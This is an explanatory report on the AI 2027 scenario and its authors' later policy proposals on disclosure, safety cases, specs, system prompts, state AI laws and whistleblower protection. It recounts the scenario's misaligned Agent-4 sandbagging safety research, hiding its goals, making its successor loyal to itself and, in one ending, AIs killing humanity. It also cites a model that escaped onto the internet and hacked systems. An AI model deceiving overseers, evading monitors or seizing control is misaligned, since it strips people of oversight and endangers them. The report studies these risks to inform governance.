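# The policy recommendations of the authors of AI 2027

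## What is AI 2027, and what did its authors recommend?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. In the story, AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds the next one faster, and by the end of 2027 a company has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. In one of the two endings, humanity is extinct by 2030.

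The authors meant AI 2027 as a forecast. Their recommendations for governments and companies are in other documents, dated from October 2024 to November 2026. In the earliest, they ask for four fairly modest transparency measures. The most ambitious describes an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors say the story's happier ending, in which the leading company slows down, is not a plan, though a reader could reasonably take it for one.

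### The authors and how they worked

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he wrote a similar but shorter scenario, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and US export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it readable.

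AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its writers drafted the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would most plausibly come next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

The authors considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than described. The year in the title was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

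### The story up to the branch

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Much of the later policy argument is about how to use this lead.

By early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is speeding up the company's own research. In January 2027 the company decides not to release the next model, Agent-2, and uses it only in-house. Internal deployment means a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are a small group at OpenBrain, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. In February China steals the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which automates coding. The company runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the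 best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed.

OpenBrain trains its models to follow a model specification, or spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles. Nobody can check whether the training worked, because staff can only watch how a model behaves, and a model that has learned to look honest will pass most of the tests that an honest one passes. Agent-4, which arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human, turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. AI 2027 attributes this to the training, most of which rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part concerned honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders could not tell honest claims from claims that merely looked honest.

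The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if the intact model had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity keep detecting the topics of deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. But DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is two months behind, and a pause might let it take the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the uproar, the White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee must decide whether to shelve Agent-4.

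In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The government spreads its AIs through the military and the civil service, and the AIs oversee a huge build-up of robots. Once there are enough robots, the AIs kill everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a weaker model, the government pools the computing power of the leading American projects, and outside researchers join the safety work. Together they switch to systems whose reasoning people can read, catch misalignment as it appears, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who luckily use their power mostly for good. In *Our first project* (2025), the post that launched the scenario, the AI Futures Project described this ending as "utopia (sort of)".

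These are the dates of the four main milestones in the race ending:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual tasks of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
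| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The first row and the last are only nine months apart because the authors assume that AI speeds up the research. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened the time to allow for help from AI. They call the size of that help the AI R&D progress multiplier. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, which means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

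The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments. The many copies of Agent-3 writing code therefore raise it only to 4, because other things hold the research up once coding takes little effort. The multiplier excludes gains from adding computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of recent AI progress. So a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reaches in June, makes overall progress only about five times faster.

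With Agent-4 the multiplier is about 50, or a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. A two-month pause would therefore lose the company about eight years of ordinary research, though less in practice, since the authors expect diminishing returns. This is why the committee's choice is so hard, and why the authors care so much about decisions that governments could make earlier, when a pause of a few months would lose only a few months of ordinary research.

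### What the disclaimer covers

AI 2027 states on its front page that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, the authors write that some people mix prediction with advice in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope that the events they depict never happen.

A second note, at the branch point, is headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The note is narrower than its heading suggests. The authors "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", but they do endorse some, such as the choice to slow down rather than race at the branch point. It is therefore accurate to say that *AI 2027* favors a slowdown by the leading company in that situation. There is no basis in the scenario for saying that it recommends that Washington pool the country's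 AI computing power under one company, even though that happens in the good ending.

AI 2027 includes a hopeful ending that its authors decline to recommend, mostly because of the question it answers. They wrote the race ending first, by following what seemed most plausible. For the hopeful ending, they returned to the same branch point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there. By then a misaligned AI is already running the company's cybersecurity, a competitor is two months behind, and a handful of people hold the decision. The authors found this ending harder to write, and it took them several attempts. At best it shows how to respond to a bad situation, and it offers little guidance on what a government should do with two years to prepare.

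AI 2027 promised recommendations that would be "quite different from what is depicted here" and pointed readers to an op-ed for a preview.

### The op-ed of October 2024

This is almost certainly TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which Kokotajlo wrote with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. It appeared on October 15, 2024, a few weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill to regulate AI. Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about the bill and still did. What they shared was a worry that the public, and even many experts, had no idea what the leading companies were building. They made four proposals, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

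- Companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even one still in development, without having to explain how they achieved it.
- Companies publish the spec, or whatever equivalent document states the goals and principles they train a model to follow.
- Companies publish their safety cases, the structured arguments, with evidence, that a system will not cause catastrophic harm, with redactions where necessary.
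- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

None of this would slow a company down. The safety cases, for instance, would not need a regulator's approval. The op-ed is also rather weak evidence of what the scenario's five authors think, since only one of them signed it, and his co-author disagreed with him about the main AI bill of the day. The two men chose transparency partly because they thought it "more likely to gain widespread support" than other rules, so the op-ed is best read as a statement of what they agreed on.

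Still, it fits the scenario closely. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that a company could build a world-changing system with only its own staff and perhaps the top of the US government aware of it. This is roughly what happens with Agent-2. Britain's AI Safety Institute doesn't know about it either, because OpenBrain agreed to share models with the Institute before deployment but defined deployment as external release. The public learns about Agent-4 only through the leak, and by then OpenBrain has sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to safety concerns because it feared they might talk.

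### The later documents and who stands behind them

AI 2027 said that its authors would set out their recommendations in later work, but in the launch post the AI Futures Project said only that it "might" do so, and named forecasting as its natural focus. The full plan came fifteen months later, with several shorter pieces before and after it. The dates here come from the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

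- June 28, 2025: *What you can do about AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. This is mostly advice to individuals about careers, reading and donations. It also has a short sketch of a world that could cope with AI research automating itself, which the project called a list of "some of our top priorities" and not a complete program. Slowing development "if necessary for safety" is already on it. So is making it practically impossible for a chief executive or a president to seize control by means of AI, which is hard to square with the committee in the slowdown ending.
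- October 28, 2025: *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, on the project's blog. The proposal here is a method. Anyone who recommends a policy should write out, step by step, a plausible course of events in which it helps.
- December 9, 2025: *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at Constellation who had worked closely with the project. Marsh wants the US government to understand AI better and to prepare for a deal with China. A note at the top warns that these are not necessarily the organization's views, though most of its employees "tentatively agree with them".
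- July 9, 2026: *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's second long scenario. This time the AI Futures Project called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other keeps to the agreement.
- August 5, 2026: *How to pace the US frontier*, also by the project, with the subtitle "Tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation". Pacing means controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed. The post has four options for doing this inside the United States, and the authors spent "the better part of a week" on them.
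- November 10 and 18, 2026: two follow-ups on the project's blog, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The project describes the second as "a concrete proposal for pacing the frontier".

The name Plan A comes from the project's internal labels, which Marsh explained in his guest post. Plan A is an international slowdown. In Plan B, the United States races ahead without a strong international agreement, then uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading company slows down with little help from government. Plan D is an unrestrained race between companies. Marsh thought Plan A was by far the best of these and also the least likely.

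*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest statement of what the authors want, though they subtitled it "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

The August post deserves less weight because the AI Futures Project said that none of its ideas were as polished as the July plan, and hoped to have "a more battle-tested proposal" within a few months. But it departs from that plan on whether domestic regulation or an international agreement should come first. In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. Four weeks later, the project wrote that it may be good to start with American rules and extend them abroad afterwards, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American ones slowed down.

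## What should AI companies make public about their systems?

The October 2024 op-ed proposed four transparency measures. By June 2025 the AI Futures Project was asking companies for five kinds of information: what their unreleased models can do, how much AI speeds up their research, why they believe their models are safe, the spec, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployed model reads before each conversation). Some companies already publish some of this, but the law requires very little of it.

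### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo gave most of the reasoning in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guesses that a leading company currently has a new capability for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He expects the delay to grow because once AIs do much of the research, a company will need fewer people for it, so fewer people will know. Its leaders might also want to keep quiet because they fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, or the government shutting them down.

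He thinks they would still tell the White House, even if their intentions were terrible. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew, and had agreed to help keep the technology out of Chinese hands, would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Nobody who knew the secret would then have much reason to share it. Any outside expert might leak it, so the White House would bring in very few, and a few dozen people would decide whether to trust the most capable AI in the world.

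Kokotajlo thinks the group would most likely decide wrongly. In some alignment failures, the AI doesn't hide the problem, so people can find and fix it, but in others it tries to keep them from noticing. If that AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's systems, a single failure may be enough for a catastrophe, and he expects a hurried, mostly automated project to produce at least a few. He also gives rough percentages for each type of misalignment, but they cover seven types while his list has six, and they add up to 95, so they deserve little weight. If the group does get alignment right, it has an obedient superhuman AI and almost nobody watching how the group uses it.

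He would let many more people examine the systems, but keep the weights secure so that terrorists can't get them. He claims, without showing a calculation, that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking safety cases, searching models for misalignment and doing alignment research. But one proposal would give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model that a company uses internally, a few hundred times the number of insiders, who are a few dozen. Many of the outside researchers would have other things to do, so headcount overstates the added brainpower, but even a small fraction of them would outnumber the insiders.

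Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. Transparency therefore helps only if that group, or someone with power over it, cares what outsiders think. In *AI 2027*, someone with that power does care. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause after the leak of October 2027, but by then OpenBrain already depends on Agent-4. The best argument for disclosure is that this reaction should come in January, when the company has only Agent-2.

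*AI 2027* also shows how a promise of openness can fail without anyone breaking it. OpenBrain keeps to its agreement with Britain's AI Safety Institute, but the agreement defines deployment as external deployment only, so in May 2027 London still knows nothing about Agent-3. In August, the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3, mainly to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. In October, the allies find out how far behind they have been. Since the scenario was published, California and New York have written much the same definition of deployment into law.

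### What internal models can do

In TIME, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that a company make an announcement whenever it observes a capability that its own safety plan counts as new and major. The company could do this anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo later proposed that once a company's models reach a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it should keep an up-to-date public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. He did not specify the benchmarks or the score.

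The leaderboard is the better proposal. A company writes its own safety plan, so it can delay an announcement by setting its thresholds high, and if the announcement is anonymous, the public has nobody to question. A leaderboard is harder to avoid, but the company would still run the tests, and a model like Agent-4 might deliberately do badly on some of them.

How often a company reports matters more as AI research speeds up. If the public is three months behind at OpenBrain's early 2026 AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, it misses four and a half months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, it misses more than twelve years of progress, before allowing for diminishing returns. By then, annual and even quarterly reports would be far out of date. The AI Futures Project warned in its summary of the scenario that a lag of a few months would become a huge gap in capability.

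Outsiders also learn less from scores than from using the model. This is why Kokotajlo wanted the ten thousand researchers to have access, under heavy monitoring, for alignment research and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Even the few outsiders who now have access can't speak freely. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post, complains that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, must justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. Its writer had just spent months on a public account of loss-of-control risk at AI companies.

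### How much AI speeds up the research

In its June 2025 post, the AI Futures Project wanted companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research, with estimates from staff surveys and from uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI. It didn't specify how often companies should report or whether the reports should go to the public or to officials, though it listed them alongside regular interviews of top researchers by government agencies and nonprofits.

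The forecast depends on this quantity, so it is odd that the request gets only one sentence. In *AI 2027*, officials easily dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as no different from hiring good assistants. They take the matter seriously in August 2027, when the multiplier is 25. A series of reports from the years when it was still 1.2 or 1.5 would have shown them whether the multiplier was rising or staying flat.

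The second possibility remains open. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found limited evidence on whether partial automation was already speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models were on a steeper trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Outsiders would be better able to settle the question if they could see inside the companies.

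Fist and colleagues list many figures that would help, including how a company's research staff and its use of AI are changing, how often humans review the AI's work, how much better the internal models are than the public ones, and how the company divides its computing power among training, other research and customers. Much of this is bookkeeping, so it is probably a better place to start than the multiplier, which nobody yet has a good way to measure.

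### Why the company thinks its models are safe

A company making a safety case has to go beyond listing test results and explain why they mean that the model is safe. Under the op-ed's proposal, the company would explain how its models will come to pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles or, failing that, why they won't cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo later added that the company should keep the document up to date, take public comments on it, and encourage employees to post their own unvetted criticisms online.

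According to the June 2025 post, a company can make the case by arguing either that its AIs are not working against it or that, even if they were, they couldn't put humanity on a catastrophic path. The word "path" covers cases like the one in AI 2027 where Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself rather than to people. Nothing visibly goes wrong at that point, but humanity's position is already precarious.

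OpenBrain never writes a public safety case. In April 2027 it generally assumes that its alignment techniques seem to work well enough, and that anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. A public safety case would put that burden on the company. In September, as evidence against Agent-4 accumulates, the less worried employees reply that it surely can't do much harm even if it is misaligned, because Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacenters. This is the second kind of argument. An outside reader might have asked who was in charge of securing the datacenters, and the answer was Agent-4 itself.

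OpenBrain might have redacted that detail for security reasons. Redaction is a bigger problem for safety cases than for the other documents, because a safety case is an argument, and a missing step makes an argument much weaker.

The op-ed asked companies only to publish their safety cases. In the later June post, companies hold back from developing or deploying better AIs if their safety cases aren't strong enough. The post doesn't say who would judge whether a safety case is strong enough.

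### The system prompt and the spec

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about something else. One was a baseball podcast that wanted a shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. This time, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

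The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* (2025) praised this last step and asked other companies to copy it. The system prompt is the easiest place to tamper with a model, because the model starts following a new instruction as soon as someone adds it. Retraining takes weeks or months, so it is less suited to a chief executive's impulsive changes. If the prompt is public, everyone can see the instruction and judge the company accordingly. The post also cites Google's image generator, which produced black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt asked for a mix of ethnicities. The prompt also told the model not to reveal this instruction.

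Neither the op-ed nor the post sets a timetable for publishing prompts. The Grok incident suggests that publication would have to be immediate. California gives companies 30 days to publish changes to their safety frameworks. Under a similar rule for prompts, xAI could have removed the offending line weeks before anyone outside the company read it.

A more patient company could instead train the bias into the model, where publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal it, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the spec as well. It doesn't ask for the rest of the training process, in which researchers and AIs turn the spec into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, because it thinks releasing all that would be impractical and nobody could sort through it. OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less published their specs. The project found them pretty boring, which it called "the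 best possible outcome".

The case for publishing an AI's spec, the document that sets out its instructions, comes from the tabletop exercises, many of which reach a crisis in which factions fight for control of superintelligent AIs. Sometimes the outcome depends on a detail of the spec. An AI that must always obey the chief executive is much more dangerous than one that follows the company's decisions only when they have gone through normal procedures, and never when they are illegal or unethical. If the spec is public, people can object to a rule of obeying the chief executive while their objections can still have an effect. Hidden loyalties are a harder problem, discussed further under oversight.

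The op-ed had given more ordinary reasons for publishing the spec. Users can then tell whether a strange behavior is intended, and researchers can collect and study unintended behaviors. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought people have a right to know what principles guide systems that are spreading through the economy and the government.

The project relies on ordinary corporate law to stop a company from publishing one spec and training its model on another. Car companies could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but they mostly don't, because investors, regulators and journalists punish a lie more harshly than silence. An employee who knew about the secret spec could report it, and prosecutors could charge the company with securities fraud. This is a reasonable answer for a company that still has to fear prosecutors. If a chief executive already controls a superintelligence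 and then decides to change the spec, the project can only hope that the AI would refuse, since its existing spec requires it to obey the law. The AI would refuse for that reason only if it had actually learned the existing spec.

A published spec records how the company wanted its model to behave, but it is no evidence that the model behaves that way. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's spec calls for honesty, and reading it would not have revealed that Agent-4 was dishonest. Publishing the spec is therefore a good defense against developers with bad intentions but a poor one against misalignment. It gives outsiders a standard to measure the model against, but the methods for doing so are immature.

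### Rivals, China and trade secrets

Competitors and the Chinese government could also read whatever AI companies publish, but Kokotajlo doubts this would speed them up much. He used to think that openness about AGI would intensify the race and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Stalin. On this view, a published safety case would mostly give Beijing information that its spies had already reported or that wouldn't help it go faster. He also suspects that company leaders and the White House will exaggerate the harm of openness because secrecy suits them.

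This argument holds up well for the first half of AI 2027, in which Chinese spies know more about Agent-2 than almost any American does, but it is weaker later on. In August 2027 the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy. By then China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but it can't find out how good Agent-4 turns out to be. It could if the results were on a public leaderboard. So by AI 2027's own account, disclosure would reveal the most to China in the same months when the American public most needs it.

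The comparison doesn't cover other American companies, which presumably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Just learning that a capability exists would help them, because it shows that the capability can be achieved. The news might also make them race harder, though Kokotajlo says they are already going as fast as they can. His claim is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

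A spec or a system prompt reveals very little about how to build a model, and capability scores show that something works but not how. The sensitive material is in the safety cases and some of the figures about research. Fist and colleagues considered the commercial and geopolitical worries manageable even for this material, because the leading companies in both countries probably understand most of the general technical measures already. They made an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't have.

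Redaction deals with part of the problem. *Make The Prompt Public* describes a spec that lists the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model knows to avoid them. The company could black out the list, say what kind of information it removed, and have independent experts confirm that it removed nothing else.

Another reply is to inform only the government. In January 2024, for example, the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to collect information privately from frontier AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finalized the rule. The op-ed's anonymous announcements and the state laws' confidential reports are milder versions of the same idea.

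Companies could keep their secrets from rivals by telling only the government, but this would bring back most of the problem that Kokotajlo started from. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, argues that officials need technical advice, and that if the information is confidential, the only experts who have it work for the companies the officials are supposed to regulate. The government could bring in academics and employees of rival companies. Rivals would readily point out one another's recklessness, but they would all tend to oppose industry-wide rules, and the government would have to pick the right academics.

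AI 2027 includes an example of disclosure to the government alone. In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are mostly interested in its use for cyberwarfare, and the president, on the advice of tech industry leaders, does little beyond adding security requirements. A scenario can't prove that real officials would behave this way, but it suggests limiting confidential reports to the truly dangerous details and publishing the rest. The authors later recommended publishing nearly all AI research, but only as part of an agreement with China, which changes the risks of publishing.

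### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the American law closest to the op-ed's proposals. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a working group on frontier models, and the legislature tried to carry out the group's recommendations in SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". New York's RAISE Act started out tougher, but the state rewrote it to resemble California's law, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws still differ, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The main duties in both apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

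The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Futures Project published a blog post that year whose title called the Code "surprisingly thoughtful". The EU column in the table below follows the Code's original text.

| Requested item | California's SB 53 (in force) | New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) |
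|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of internal models | Nothing public; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule that the state accepts | A description to the EU's AI Office when the model goes on the market |
| Research speed-ups | Nothing | Nothing | No figure |
| Safety case | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments at release | The same | A detailed justification to the AI Office; a public summary where the risks make one necessary |
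| Spec | Nothing | Nothing | To the AI Office |
| System prompt | Nothing | Nothing | To the AI Office |

The Code comes closest on specs and prompts, but the reader is a European regulator and not the public.

The American laws mostly require a document about procedure. The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The AI Futures Project suggested a similar rule for specs.

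SB 53 and New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. This leaves a gap, because a company that kept its best model in-house, as OpenBrain did, would owe the public no report on it. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules with a similar trigger, under which a company would publish a summary of a model's tests when it deployed the model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability.

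The states do require large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They could also arrive after the model they cover is obsolete, if the forecast is even roughly right. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is running Agent-3 about two months after deciding to keep Agent-2 in-house.

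State laws on incident reporting also leave a gap, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report one, and New York gives them 72 hours. The definition covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model, and incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. In 2026, a model that OpenAI was using internally got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Fist and colleagues say that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

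Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives some legal force to what companies publish, but the fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the law was amended. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws are also at some risk, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

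In August 2026, Fist and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of the information they wanted was under no disclosure requirement. They sorted it into five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, AI's ability to do AI research, each company's progress in automating its research, its risk management and incidents, and its spec. State and federal law required almost no public disclosure on the first three. State laws covered part of the fourth but required nothing specific to automated research.

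They would make only some of this compulsory. They want Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and specs, and to protect whistleblowers. They would let companies decide whether to publish technical figures, including those on capabilities and research automation, with employees and industry bodies pressing for a return to earlier openness. They point out that as recently as 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training method and data.

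Here they disagree with Kokotajlo, who wanted regulations or executive orders as well as voluntary commitments. His position is stronger if his account of the incentives is right. Companies published freely in 2020, when they had little to lose by it. The figures matter most once AI is doing the research, and by then a company's leaders have strong reasons to stop reporting them, so a voluntary norm might well fail just before it was needed. The case for leaving it voluntary is stronger if AI research speeds up slowly, because Congress would then have time to notice the norm weakening and replace it.

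Two bills in Congress would close some of the gaps for internal models. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Of everything in these texts, this requirement is closest to the speed-up reports that the AI Futures Project asked for, though it would produce a single alert rather than a series of measurements. Fist and colleagues think that covering specs would require a new bill.

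## What protection do whistleblowers need?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon in May 2027 requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will blow the whistle. Losing these people matters little to OpenBrain because AI already does so much of the work. The safety team's memo still reaches the *New York Times* in October.

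The leak pushes the White House into overseeing OpenBrain, but it comes before the story branches, so it also happens in the race ending. A whistleblower can therefore force a decision without ensuring that it is a good one.

### Why the warning would come from employees

If Kokotajlo is right about secrecy, hardly anyone else could give the warning. Customers never see an internal model, and evaluators see only what the company shows them. A few officials would know, but in the AI Futures Project's post on secret training, Kokotajlo expects the White House to side with the company. He adds in a footnote that the White House could help prevent leaks and discredit leakers, and that probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

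Automation also makes employees a weaker safeguard. With fewer people on the project, there are fewer witnesses, and each is easier to identify and replace. Kokotajlo expects security teams to want the AI's help in identifying possible leakers. He also asks, but does not answer, whether the AIs themselves should alert the public or the government if their developers become corrupt. That might help against a corrupt chief executive, but Agent-4 would be very unlikely to report itself. Legal protection is therefore most useful before AI takes over the research, while a company still needs its staff.

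### Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting. According to the NZ Herald, he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety", and he says Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024.

OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused, or who signed and broke the promise, risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so the public couldn't learn about it as long as everyone signed. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity worth about $1.7 to $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

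He described his refusal in a forum comment on May 11, and Vox published an investigation of the agreements on May 17. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman promised the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, though Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had signed off on it. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from it. Anthropic said in July that it had been removing similar terms since June 1.

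Kokotajlo kept his right to criticize OpenAI, but he still had to follow the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined. Those terms would matter more than a ban on criticism to someone who wants to warn the public about a model the company is hiding.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Kokotajlo helped organize. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

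- Stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of the company over risks.
- Create an anonymous process for raising concerns.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Don't retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April.

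Some companies have since done much more than others. As of January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scores them on whether they have said that their secrecy agreements don't block safety reports. It gave Anthropic ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies zero.

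The OpenAI dispute remains the clearest case of a disclosure changing what an AI company did, and a comparable one from 2026 is hard to find. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and his post about it had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Coxon warned that AI could end humanity, which is hard for a company or a regulator to act on, whereas Kokotajlo had exposed a particular contract clause that OpenAI could delete.

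In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) assessed the letter's claims at length, but noted that the letter gave no specific justification for them. Much of the evidence is presumably confidential, so the signatories couldn't have published it without risking their jobs.

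### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. But an AI company can train a model that may be misaligned, use it in-house and overrule its own safety team without clearly breaking the law. The legal research group LawAI notes that the signatories of the 2024 letter called ordinary protections insufficient for this reason.

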